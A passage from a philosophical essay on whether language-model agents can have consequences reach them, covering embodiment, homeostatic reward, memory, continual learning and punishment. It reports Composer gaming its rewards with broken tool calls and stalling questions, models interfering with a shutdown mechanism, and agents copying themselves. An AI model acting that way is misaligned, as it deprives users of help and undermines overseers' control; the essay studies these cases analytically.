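In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues describe much of this in terms of reinforcement learning. They divide an agent into sensors, a policy that chooses actions, and actuators that carry them out. In most simulations, events mostly can't affect these parts. Losing a game, for example, doesn't impair a program's view of the next one. In an embodied agent, all three parts belong to the environment, so the environment can change them.

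A delivery robot that has to return to a charger can illustrate their main terms:

- **Sensitivity** is the capacity of states of the world to change the agent's sensors, policy or actuators. Dust on the robot's camera changes what it can see.
- **A terminal state** is one from which the agent can reach no other state, whatever it does. The robot is in one if its battery is flat and nobody will come to recharge it. An agent that faces such states is **mortal**.
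- **Integrity** is the ability to avoid terminal states. If the robot has five minutes of charge left and the charger is ten minutes away, it has already lost its integrity, though it is still moving.
- **Vulnerability** is the extent to which changes to the agent's parts make a terminal state more likely. The dust makes the robot vulnerable if it can no longer find the charger.

In reinforcement learning, a "terminal" state ends an episode, after which the experimenter resets everything and the program plays again. Christov-Moore and colleagues use the word for a state with no such continuation. They rank events as more irreversible the more time and energy it takes to undo them, and they place terminal states at the extreme of this scale. They also define terminal states relative to the agent, so a robot that can do nothing to bring about its own rescue is in a terminal state even if a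 passer-by might rescue it.

A terminal state has zero empowerment because the agent cannot leave it. Empowerment can also be lower near a terminal state, depending on how many steps ahead it is calculated. Suppose an agent in a long corridor can step left, step right or stay put, and one end of the corridor is a pit with no way out. In one step, the agent can reach three cells from beside the pit, counting the pit itself, and three from the middle of the corridor, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, in both places. In two steps, it can reach five cells from the middle (2.32 bits) but only four from beside the pit (2 bits). Over three steps, the figures are 2.81 and 2.32 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to move away from the pit only if it looks at least two steps ahead.

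The converse does not hold. A person tied to a chair in the dark may have almost no empowerment but is still alive and may have a great deal at stake. Empowerment can therefore help explain why an agent would avoid death, but it cannot measure whether things matter to the agent.

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that ordinary simulated learners already have some embodiment in their formal sense, because rewards in the simulation change the policy. The simulation usually leaves the rest of the agent unchanged, including its senses, its range of actions and its method of learning. Designers could make these parts vulnerable too, for example by blurring a program's vision when its energy is low, weakening its motors as damage builds up or erasing parts of its memory. Software can therefore meet these conditions to a considerable degree, even though the paper's title includes the word "physical".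 Living organisms remain the extreme case, because the physical world can alter any part of them, whereas a simulation can damage only the parts its programmer has allowed it to damage.

### A reward that depends on need

If an agent has to keep itself going, the value of an outcome should depend on its present condition. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for this. Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. For a single quantity with level h and ideal level, or set point, h*, the simplest version of their "drive" is the distance between the two:

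D(h) = |h* − h|

The reward for an outcome that changes the level by k is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(h) − D(h + k)

Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal adds 3. At level 6, the meal reduces the distance from 4 to 1, so the reward is +3. At level 10, the same meal increases the distance from 0 to 3, so the reward is −3.

This simple version gives a starving animal no more reward for a meal than a moderately hungry one. Keramati and Gutkin therefore allow the drive to grow faster than the distance. Their general formula includes the case in which drive is the square of the distance, which makes food more rewarding the hungrier the animal is:

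| Level before the meal | Distance before and after | Reward, using distance | Reward, using squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6, then 3 | +3 | +27 |
| 6 | 4, then 1 | +3 | +15 |
| 8 | 2, then 1 | +1 | +3 |
| 10 | 0, then 3 | −3 | −9 |

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also stays as close as possible to the set point over time, provided that it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last levels. For example, an agent could go from level 6 to level 10 in two steps by passing through level 9, for rewards of +3 and then +1, or by dropping to level 1 and then recovering, for rewards of −5 and then +9. Both routes total 4, although the second brings the agent close to starvation. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first route is worth 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 and the second −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1, so the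 agent prefers the safer route.

The theory also accounts for behaviour that prevents a need from arising. In one experiment, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol and the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response from the reward formula. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach to newer artificial agents, whose environment includes the processes inside their own bodies.

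A homeostatic reward does not by itself make an agent mortal. If an agent starves from level 6 and dies at level 0, the simple formula gives it a total reward of 4 − 10 = −6, before discounting, and nothing after that. A designer could get the agent to accept death by adding a bonus of 7 for finishing some fatal task. Under this formula, death is just another bad level. The level must have some further consequence, such as a rule that the agent cannot act once the level reaches 0.

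### Survival as one goal among others

Ma and Narayanan think defenders of biological accounts overstate the importance of survival. In their view, survival is just a difficult, long-term goal pursued in a changing world. Organisms need intelligence to survive, but a digital agent would need intelligence too if it had a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex environment.

This is a good answer to anyone who says that only organisms can be intelligent. It does not refute premise 2, which is about whose goal it is, not how hard the goal is to achieve. Somebody can give Ma and Narayanan's online worker another target if it misses its earnings target, but a bacterium that fails to feed itself dies and can't have another goal.

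That difference is real, but it does not show that an agent's own goals must all concern survival. The dying man who forgives his brother is not keeping himself alive. Because Barandiaran and colleagues assess each kind of interaction separately, a strictly biological reading of their definition would count him as an agent when he sips water but not when he speaks. They can avoid this result because they allow an agent to maintain more than its body. A person's habits and place in a family also lapse without upkeep, and words of forgiveness may help to sustain them. *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010) likewise considers whether habits could form identities of their own, beyond the organism's.

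A person whom nothing could injure or kill would raise a similar problem. Such a person could still plan a picnic and be disappointed by rain, and most of us would readily call this agency. A defender of premise 2 can answer that even this person's friendships and skills would fade through neglect. The answer is plausible, but it changes the premise from requiring that an agent risk its existence to requiring only that it risk losing some pattern that its own activity sustains. A program might be able to meet that requirement.

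### Whether agency explains what organisms do

Some philosophers of biology question the premise that bacteria and other simple organisms are agents. Samir Okasha distinguishes the claim that organisms really are agents from the claim that they merely act as if they were. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Okasha says that agency often seems "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity. Biologists use "plasticity" more loosely than Abel and colleagues do, to mean an organism's ability to respond differently as circumstances change. They have long known about this ability, so calling it agency may explain nothing new.

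In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) go further and call the agency perspective theoretically unsound. They hold that explaining what an organism does by "its agency" is circular. On DiFrisco's account, natural selection explains why organisms pursue the goals they do, and talk of an organism's "decisions" is shorthand for the mechanisms that control its behaviour.

The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticise, replies that agency in this sense is a physical process that involves no conscious desire and that scientists can test for. With two colleagues, Sultan defines it as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating itself in response to what it encounters. Defenders can also point to behavioural drive. If some animals start eating a new plant, they expose their descendants to new pressures, and the species may evolve in a different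 direction. This consequence is unusually persistent, but it does little to support either side because conventional evolutionary theory already includes it. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter accept that agency still needs a proper scientific theory, and Potter suggests starting with ways to measure its different dimensions.

The objection to feedback rests on the fact that a bacterium's existence depends on what it does. Nobody denies this, but Okasha's doubt exposes a gap in the argument. If agency is only flexible response, many programs have it. If agency is self-maintenance, biologists can describe it without the word "agency", and philosophers still have to show why self-maintenance is what makes something an agent.

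### Designed needs and simulated needs

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) regard a bacterium as a basic agent whose goal is survival. They argue that current AI systems, including language models, lack even this basic agency, mainly because they pursue objectives that people set in advance. They leave open whether future artificial systems could have basic agency without being conscious.

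An outside origin cannot be the whole problem. If chemists built a bacterium molecule by molecule, it would need sugar as much as any other bacterium. Natural bacteria did not choose their needs either. Formosa and colleagues themselves compare AI systems to people who absorbed their values under oppression. Such people may lack full autonomy, but they are still agents, so the comparison suggests that imposed values threaten autonomy more than agency.

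A better test is whether the need depends on anything besides the set point the designer chose. In the example of the meal, the programmer can change the set point from 10 to 4, and the agent will then keep itself at 4 with no ill effects. Nobody can make a bacterium thrive on less sugar by relabelling the amount it needs, because that amount follows from how the rest of the cell works. Christov-Moore and colleagues' proposals bring simulated agents closer to the bacterium. If low energy blurs an agent's vision and weakens its movements, level 4 is bad for whatever the agent is trying to do, even if the programmer makes 4 the set point.

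They also describe simulated agents that received no reward for surviving. The agents' only objective was to keep their future states and actions as varied as possible. They went straight to food when their energy was low and explored otherwise. They avoided death because a dead agent can no longer vary its states or actions. The researchers chose the objective, but food was valuable to the agents because of how their simulated bodies worked.

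A critic can answer that a simulated need is no more a need than simulated rain is wet. But a game of chess on a computer is a real game of chess, because chess consists in a pattern of moves, whatever the pieces are made of. Whether needs are more like rain or like chess depends on how one defines self-maintenance. For Jonas, it was an organism's continual exchange of matter with the world, which a simulation only depicts. Barandiaran and colleagues define it by how processes depend on one another, which makes needs more like chess. They hope that researchers will eventually be able to tell from a simulation's equations alone whether it contains an agent, without being told what the variables represent.

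Even so, most simulated needs differ from a bacterium's. A bacterium's parts break down unless it replaces them, but a number in a computer's memory doesn't change by itself, so a simulated creature grows hungry only because a line of code subtracts from its energy at every step. One can regard that line as a law of nature in the creature's world, since bacteria did not write the laws of chemistry either. But the computer that runs the creature really needs electricity and repairs, and the creature does nothing to secure them. A program that had to obtain its own electricity, and would stop for good if it failed, would have a real need whether or not simulated needs are real.

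## Whether consequences reach an agent built on a language model

Language-model agents do not normally have to obtain their own electricity, so a mistake rarely threatens their existence. A mistake can still affect what they do later, but its effect can differ between parts of the agent. It may leave a trace in the harness, which is the software around the model, without changing the model itself.

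### A payment that fails

Suppose the agent that runs the shop tries to pay a dairy and leaves a digit out of the account number. The model cannot move money itself, so it writes a tool call, which is text that names the payment tool and gives the amount and the account. The harness turns this text into a request to the bank's system, which returns an error.

| Step | What it leaves behind | How long that lasts |
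|---|---|---|
| The bank rejects the payment | An unpaid bill, and perhaps a locked account if the error recurs | Until someone pays the bill or the bank lifts the lock |
| The harness adds the error to the context, the text that the model reads before each action | The error message | Until the session ends or the harness removes older text |
| The context fills up and the model writes a summary to continue from | Whatever the summary includes about the error | As long as later summaries repeat it |
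| The agent saves a note with the correct number | A line in a file | Until someone deletes or overwrites it |
| The model processes all of this text | No change in its parameters | Until the developers train a new version |

Within the session, the failure affects the next action. The model reads the error, checks the invoice and sends the right number. A month later, the failure can affect the model's actions only through the note and the state of the shop's affairs. The note has an effect only if the harness puts it back into the context and the model acts on it. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that saved notes work like summaries of a full context, because in both cases a model compresses information for a later instance to use.

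The wording of the record matters too. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that these agents remain "stateless" despite their memory and tools. Any continuity depends on how earlier text is selected and summarised, and a small change of phrasing can produce very different behaviour. If the note says only "dairy payment failed", the agent may stop buying from the dairy. This sensitivity is a good reason to think that consequences reach such agents unreliably, but a weaker reason to call them stateless, because the notes are part of the agent and they do change.

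### Learning after deployment

The parameters stay the same because companies normally freeze them before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training, freezing, evaluation and deployment. Developers may later use feedback to train a new version, but the version in use does not learn, so a coding assistant can repeat a mistake that its users have corrected many times. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it is reading stored text.

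*Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that praising a language model does not change its parameters either. One reason to keep the parameters fixed is that a neural network that learns new things tends to overwrite old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Another is that users could erode the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, even without meaning to, because its effects are stored in the same parameters as everything else.

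Most learning after deployment in 2026 has therefore relied on notes, summaries and longer contexts. The forum post *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that changes to the parameters may come sooner than many researchers assume, and one company already makes them frequently. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor, which sells a programming tool, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor releases a version of the model and records what users do with its work, including whether they keep its edits and whether they send a dissatisfied reply. It converts these reactions into rewards, uses them to adjust all the parameters, then tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison test with users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%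 and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

The rewards also taught Composer two behaviors that Cursor did not want. At first, the engineers discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, because it then received no negative reward. The engineers responded by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell sharply until the engineers changed the reward again.

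A broken tool call had a real consequence, because the user did not get the help they had asked for. The error could also reach the model's context, but the training process discarded the example, so the consequence never reached the parameters. Immediate feedback and lasting learning are therefore separate, and a consequence can reach the model through one but not the other. Cursor's method also pools the reactions of many users. Someone who rejects an edit in the morning may use a slightly different version of Composer in the evening, but that version has learned from billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), very few of which concern that person's code.

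### The case against autonomous agency

Xabier Barandiaran's 2009 account of agency requires a system that maintains itself. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply that account to ChatGPT and similar systems and conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent. It does not make or maintain itself, and it "is not even directly affected by" its own activity, because processing a prompt leaves no trace in the model. They also find it hard to say what the individual would be, since the text changes as it passes through, the mathematical operations stay fixed, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is computing.

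Barandiaran and Almendros also find that the model has no norms of its own, since it does not deteriorate when idle and its developers choose which errors training reduces. They add that a model can often find mistakes in its previous answer when asked, but does not notice them otherwise. They are less sceptical that the model is the source of what it does. A prompt starts the process, but each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly determines what it writes next. Software that lets it plan, use tools and keep notes adds to this influence.

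Barandiaran and Almendros consider language models more than mere tricks. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" that can carry out tasks whose purposeful structure comes from the human writing it was trained on. They accept that philosophers who define the mind by its processing of representations can readily call language models agents. Their own conclusion depends on the embodied theories of mind they prefer.

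Giving models tools addresses part of this case. When a payment fails, the error message alerts the model, as a person's question used to, and the model can correct itself without further help. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), this teaches a model to back out of dead ends and try another approach. The observation that models overlook their mistakes until someone asks therefore gives this case much less support than it once did.

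Barandiaran and Almendros discuss memory through a comparison with Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written notes to regain the agency that amnesia took from him. The comparison partly undermines their argument, because if notes can do this for Leonard, it is hard to see why a log could not give a language-model agent some continuity. They could answer that Leonard already has needs and habits for his notes to serve. This is a fair point about norms, but it does not support the claim that the agent is unaffected by the consequences of its actions. That claim is true only if the model is considered without its log, since the failed payment changes the log and the agent's later actions depend on it.

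Habits could still supply norms, as Barandiaran's earlier account allows. An agent that writes itself a rule, follows it and revises it based on the results has something like a habit. But unlike a habit, which fades without use, a rule in a file stays there whether or not the agent acts on it. Notes alone therefore do not give an agent a pattern that it must keep up or lose.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because users' reactions to Composer's actions change the parameters of the model itself within hours, though only through Cursor's servers. The engineers still set the standard by which those actions succeed or fail. When Composer learned to ask questions instead of editing, they changed the reward, and the standard changed with it. Butlin, for whom the right history of learning is enough, could still count Composer as an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros would not. Both sides can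 agree about how Composer works, so their remaining disagreement is about where an agent's standards must come from.

### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as divided between a model, which is a learned predictor that produces text, and a harness, which is engineered software that stores the memory, determines which tools are available, and sets the rules for retrying and stopping. The paper takes no position on whether the result has a mind. The model has access to what the harness handles only when the harness writes it into the model's context. The name alludes to Descartes, who separated the mind from the body, but this cut divides what in a person would be a single system of control. In a brain, the parts that predict are closely connected to the parts that move muscles, store memories and process sensation. Prediction evolved there because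 it improved control, while a language model learns to predict first and engineers add the control afterwards.

The harness, the software that runs the model, determines which consequences reach it. Suppose the shop's payment fails because the bank's system is briefly overloaded. The harness may retry without calling the model, and if the second attempt works, the model receives only a report of success. Another harness might pass on every error, or stop the whole run after three. The same model would have different experience to work with in each case. According to the paper, even superficial changes in how the software formats its messages can change an agent's behaviour, and designers do not fully understand which facts a model needs to regulate what it does.

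According to the paper, even extensive training in realistic environments would not remove the cut, because the cut concerns how an agent runs, not how its model learned. A model can work behind the same interface whether it was trained to predict text, by reinforcement, or both. Composer, for example, could use its trick with broken tool calls only because each call had to pass through software that could reject it.

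Training changes how control is divided between the model and the harness. Developers increasingly reward models for the outcome of long sequences of tool use, and a model can then learn when to retry, when to stop and what to write down. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* expects control to keep moving into the model this way. The interface remains, but fewer of the important decisions depend on rules in the harness.

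The paper also bears on the developmental claim that a system must live with consequences to become an agent. People write down what worked, what failed and how they fixed it, so a model trained on human writing can start with lessons from consequences that other people faced. Such second-hand experience evidently helps up to a point, much as Mr Jones could learn about grass from a gardening book but would not learn from it that his own sprinkler leaks. The paper argues that training on human records likewise leaves a model with a poor sense of what will work with a particular tool in a particular place, and that small errors can compound when the model acts on its own. It lists as an open question whether learning from these records is enough for robust agency.

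### A prediction about the loop

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) predicted that the loop between a language model's actions and its perception of their effects would soon become tighter. They started from active inference, a neuroscience theory that living things try to reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense. For example, someone who expects a tidy kitchen and finds a messy one can reduce the difference by revising the expectation or by cleaning up.

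On their view, language models already acted on the world in 2023, because their text ended up on web pages, in other software and in the plans of their users. What they mostly lacked was a way to perceive the results. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and little of what the previous generation had caused found its way into the training. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways of closing the gap, each tighter than the one before:

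- A model's outputs appear on the internet, and developers train the next model on them.
- Developers use conversations with users to fine-tune later versions of the same model.
- The model's outputs and the users' responses update it continuously.

The prediction about speed has held up, though unevenly. Within a session, an agent can now act, see the result and act again hundreds of times. Kulveit and colleagues regarded learning from the context as only a minimal version of the loop, because it does not feed into later training. Composer, by contrast, is trained on users' reactions, but these are collected in batches, so its training falls between their second and third routes. With an update every five hours, it can change about 1,750 times as often as a model updated once a year. However, most widely used chatbots still had frozen parameters at the start of 2026.

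Kulveit and colleagues also expected a tighter feedback loop to make models more like agents, and to give them a drive to change the world to match their predictions. Composer did learn to influence the feedback it received. But it learned this from rewards that Cursor had designed, and reinforcement learning would produce the same behaviour without any drive to reduce prediction error. The episode therefore supports the general idea that feedback makes a system choose actions for their results, but it provides little evidence about active inference.

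They further predicted that models would become more aware of themselves. They illustrate this with a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help this person find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand would work much better. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, suggests that what matters about having a body may be that movement helps an animal distinguish what it causes from what happens to it. Ward also reviews experiments on what models know about themselves. In one, researchers trained models to make risky decisions, and the models could then describe this tendency although the training text never mentioned it. Those models did not learn continuously from the effects of their actions on users, so some self-knowledge is possible without the tight loop, but research has yet to show how much the loop adds.

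### Who bears the result

Even when a consequence can change an agent, that agent may have copied itself or stopped running by the time anyone investigates. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and also consults models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and nobody acknowledges the one that approved the connection. One could count the assistant and its copies as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

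Hu and Rong argue that this is more than a problem of identification. Even if investigators found the right program, a penalty might have nothing to act on. They distinguish knowing about a consequence from being changed by it, and illustrate the difference with patients who had damage to a part of the brain behind the forehead. In a gambling experiment, these patients could explain which choices were risky and predict the outcomes, yet they went on making harmful choices. For a penalty to change the one who receives it, Hu and Rong say, there must be a body in the functional sense, which meets four conditions:

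- **Boundary:** there is a definite entity that the penalty can harm.
- **Locus of accumulation:** the effects of penalties build up in one continuing place.
- **Consolidation:** the record of an event turns into a lasting part of the system's structure.
- **Substrate response:** whatever produces the system's future actions depends on that lasting record.

They derive the conditions from the standard justifications of punishment, each of which assumes that somebody continues to exist and can receive it:

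| Justification | What punishment is meant to do | What it requires, according to Hu and Rong |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Make the prospect of a penalty affect choices | All four conditions |
| Rehabilitation | Change the offender's dispositions | All four conditions |
| Retribution | Make the one who did wrong bear the response | At least a boundary and a locus |
| Incapacitation | Prevent the offender from acting again | A boundary, a locus and substrate response |

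Hu and Rong conclude that present language-model agents meet none of the conditions. They argue that a model has no real boundary, because attackers can talk it out of its trained character. It has no single locus, because operators can clear the context, move the memory to another agent and run many copies. In one experiment they cite, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B copied itself in 90% of trials. Nothing consolidates, because the parameters do not change during use. The model also has no substrate response, because telling it about its punishment only adds words to its context, and the punishment vanishes when someone removes them.

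A shop agent, though, might keep the same log and bank account for a year. In March an inspector fines it $500 for selling ice cream past its date. The agent records the fine, adds a rule to its permanent instructions, and checks the dates on every later delivery. Its log gives it a locus, the new rule is a form of consolidation, and its later actions depend on both. Its boundary is the set of files and accounts that belong to it. An attacker might get past that boundary, but that wouldn't by itself show that the agent isn't an individual, since people who fall for fraud are still individuals.

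Hu and Rong would reply that the rule is only text and that the parameters haven't changed. But they describe an agent as a composite of parameters, prompts, tools, memory and credentials, so it is inconsistent to look for a response in the parameters alone. Their better argument is that the shop agent's memory lasts only as long as its operator wants it to. The operator can delete the rule or start again from a copy made in February, and then no successor of the agent that paid the fine will remember it. Hu and Rong therefore also require what they call a non-fungible identity, one that is hard to copy, hard to reset and expensive to abandon. The shop agent can meet weak versions of all four conditions and still lack such an identity.

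In Composer's case, penalties do change the model's parameters, but they come from a great many users at once, the next batch of training can overwrite the changes, and Cursor could keep an older version running. Neither example shows what Hu and Rong call consequence reception, in which one continuing individual acts, suffers a penalty and durably changes as a result.

Deterrence may not require an agent to remember past penalties. People who have never paid a fine still avoid parking where a fine is posted. Likewise, an agent that aims to save money and reads about the fine before each order has a reason to check the dates, even if it has no record of an earlier penalty. It needs a goal that the penalty would set back and a correct expectation that the penalty will follow. Rehabilitation is different because it means changing the offender, and an agent that loses every record of its offence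 has not changed.

Giving the agent a robot body would not solve the problem. If the police confiscate the robot, its owner can load the same program into another one. Hu and Rong consider "mortal computation", in which a program depends so closely on the imperfections of one piece of hardware that nobody can simply copy it. This would make the agent harder to replace, although another system could still learn to imitate its behaviour closely enough to take its place. It also would not ensure that the agent learned from a penalty.

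### Human owners and registered AI companies

The law usually makes a person or company responsible for each agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot invented a policy on fares for bereaved travellers. The airline had not approved the chatbot's answer, but it could pay and could take more care in future. Hu and Rong object to cases where the responsible person has little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For now, Hu and Rong would allow agents in high-stakes work only under a human who can intervene as fast as the agent acts, can always stop it, and is liable in proportion to that control.

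Arbel and colleagues agree that the law must be able to trace each agent to a human, but think this is not enough. If an employee attacks a customer, punishing only the employer would be perverse, because the employer may have been unable to foresee the attack. They therefore propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a registered legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Every action on its behalf would need a secure digital certificate, and the AI system in charge could give its subordinates limited permissions.

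The A-corp is meant to give the law a stable target without settling how to count the programs inside it. Arbel and colleagues reason that any AI system with long-term goals needs money and computing power, so one that runs an A-corp would guard the company's resources and share control only with systems with the same goals. Companies that chose badly would lose their money and disappear. Those that remained would behave like single agents with consistent aims, and would avoid breaking the law because paying damages would leave them less to spend on those aims.

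Hu and Rong accept that this could produce an identity that is hard to copy or abandon, but deny that it would produce consequence reception. They argue that the company would pay any fine, while the AI systems that made the decision would stay the same. Bankruptcy would remove badly run companies, but the systems inside them would learn nothing from it. Those systems might also value their own survival over the company's, and escape with a copy of themselves when the company got into trouble. As evidence, Hu and Rong cite an experiment with more than 100,000 trials, in which several leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism. But the models did this to finish a task they had been given, which fits Arbel and colleagues' picture of systems that protect whatever their goals require at least as well as it fits self-preservation.

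A fine on an A-corp would be a persistent consequence for the systems that run it, even if it changed none of their parameters. With less money for computing, they could do less next month and would have to plan around the loss. Hu and Rong require a lasting change in the decision-maker, while Arbel and colleagues require only a lasting change in its circumstances and a decision-maker that can foresee it. The latter arrangement is much easier to build with present models, but it works only as long as the systems want something that the company's money can buy.

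## Consequences in virtual worlds

A fine takes real money from a company, but an agent in a video game can lose only game money. A critic may say that this loss is not a consequence because it happens only on a screen. Whether the critic is right depends partly on what virtual things are, and on whether someone who deals only with them really acts. It also depends on the particular world, because some virtual worlds preserve the effects of a choice for years and others lose them when the player looks away.

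### Whether virtual events really happen

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers defends virtual realism, the view that virtual objects are real objects made of data. A sword in an online game is a structure of bits on a server. It exists whether or not anyone is looking at it, and it has effects. When a player swings it, the server lowers a monster's health and the image changes on every nearby player's screen. Chalmers therefore considers the sword a real digital object and the swing a real digital event.

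Still, only some virtual things are real things of the ordinary kind. A virtual calculator is a calculator because it does sums, but a virtual kitten is not a kitten, because kittens are animals. The same distinction separates computer chess, which is chess, from simulated rain, which is not rain. A virtual fire burns nobody, but a virtual debt may be a real debt if the lender can make the player pay.

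Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman argued in 2019, against an earlier version of this view, that virtual objects are fictions. On their account, the data serve as a prop in a game of make-believe, like a stick that a child calls a sword. Both sides accept that the server's record changes and that the player's later options depend on it. A persistent consequence requires only that, so the disagreement has limited bearing on agency.

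### Acting through an avatar

The philosopher J. David Velleman grants that virtual bodies are fictional but argues that people really act with them. His main example is Second Life, an online world where users talk, trade and even marry through humanlike figures they control, called avatars. A user who has been sitting at a desk may say "I ran all the way". Velleman holds that the user "literally performs fictional actions" rather than pretending to act. In his view, the running is fictional because the legs do not exist, but the user really is the one who did it.

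The argument starts from the differences between Second Life and children's make-believe. Children can turn a pirate ship into a spaceship by saying so, while a Second Life user who wants a ship has to build or buy one. If one child pretends to stab another, it is undecided whether the wound is fatal until they agree. In a virtual world, each action has a definite result, and some places are unknown to every player until an avatar goes there. Because players can't decide these things by pretending, they bring their own attitudes to the world. They are curious about what lies over the hill, and they weigh the price of a virtual house against other things they could buy.

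The last step of Velleman's argument concerns skill. Beginners think about which keys to press, but practised users do not. A tennis player who tries to make the racket hit the ball will probably miss, so the player treats the racket as part of the arm and hits the ball. Similarly, a skilled user intends to walk through a door, not to make an avatar walk through it. The user's own beliefs and desires thus control the avatar directly, as people's beliefs and desires control their bodies. Velleman concludes that, in the respects that matter for agency, the avatar is the user's body in that world.

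The argument does not require an AI system that controls an avatar to have any other body. Velleman mentions a quadriplegic user whose avatar runs, and describes a person's body as the avatar that the person has by default. The virtual world also resists a program just as it resists a person. But the argument assumes a player with beliefs and desires. Velleman describes a character in Second Life as a fictional body joined to a real mind, and says of characters run by clever software that there appears to be "nobody home". That was an impression of programs much simpler than current language models, so it settles little about those models. Still, the conclusion applies to an AI system only if the system has a mind of the relevant kind, and Himmelreich's argument about Jim and the ball-shooting machine has the same limit.

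Language models also make the two kinds of play harder to tell apart. In make-believe, a child can say that the pirate is angry without being angry, whereas users of Second Life act on their own feelings. A language model that plays a greedy merchant because its instructions describe one looks more like the child. One could reply that the greed controls what the merchant buys and sells, wherever it came from. But the child also has motives outside the game, and stops playing when dinner is ready. One could test whether a model has motives of its own by looking for what stays the same when its role changes.

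If the AI system does act, its virtual losses may affect its future more than a person's virtual losses affect theirs. A user whose avatar goes bankrupt can switch off the computer and go to work. A system that acts only in that world has no such alternative unless its operator moves it elsewhere.

### Four requirements

For choices in a virtual world to feed back to the agent as they do in a physical one, the world needs four features:

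- **Stable rules:** the same action in the same circumstances has the same results, or at least the same odds.
- **Stored state:** results remain when the agent is not looking at them.
- **No free reset:** the agent cannot cancel a bad result at no cost by starting again.
- **Effects on later options:** results change what the agent can do next, and not only its score.

Three examples meet these requirements to different degrees:

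| Requirement | Chess | Minecraft | A world generated by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rules | Yes | Yes, until an update changes the code | Roughly, as far as the model has learned them |
| Stored state | The position on the board | A saved file of the world | Recent images |
| No free reset | Only until the game ends | Depends on the mode and on backups | No, because each session starts afresh |
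| Effects on later options | Yes, a player without a queen cannot move it | Yes, better tools give access to new materials | Yes, during the session |

A chess player who loses the queen on move 10 must manage without it, but only until the next game. Consequences last longer in Minecraft, where players dig up blocks and build with them. A player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds, so an afternoon's work lets the player do new things the following week. In the ordinary survival mode, a player who dies returns to life but normally drops everything they were carrying, while in "hardcore" mode they can't return to life in that world. The game offers both weak and strong versions of the third requirement, although anyone with the saved file can restore an older copy.

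The third column describes a newer kind of world. Google DeepMind's Genie models turn a description into a scene that a user can move around in, by predicting each image from the earlier ones and the user's actions. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a researcher explains that the model simulates effects such as spilled water and rain without a game engine. This means no separate file records where a ball is. If the ball rolls behind a wall, its position depends on what the model can recover from earlier images.

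### How long generated worlds last

Early generated worlds failed both the second and third requirements. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft, based each new image on the previous one. Willison (2024) noted that a player who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground would then find a completely new world. An agent in Oasis could therefore have escaped the consequences of any mistake by looking up. Genie 2, which Google DeepMind (2024) presented as an endless source of worlds for training and testing agents, partly solved this problem.

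Genie 3 followed in August 2025. It produces 24 images a second and draws on up to a minute of earlier detail, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Its worlds stay consistent for several minutes. Subscribers in the United States could try it from January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). Genie 4 came in October, with improvements including sound, more advanced physics and steering by Google's Gemini models (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). An experience can last at most about two minutes, up from one, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). This appears to be a limit on each session, so it is compatible with the longer figure for Genie 3 and doesn't show how long a Genie 4 world would stay consistent without that limit.

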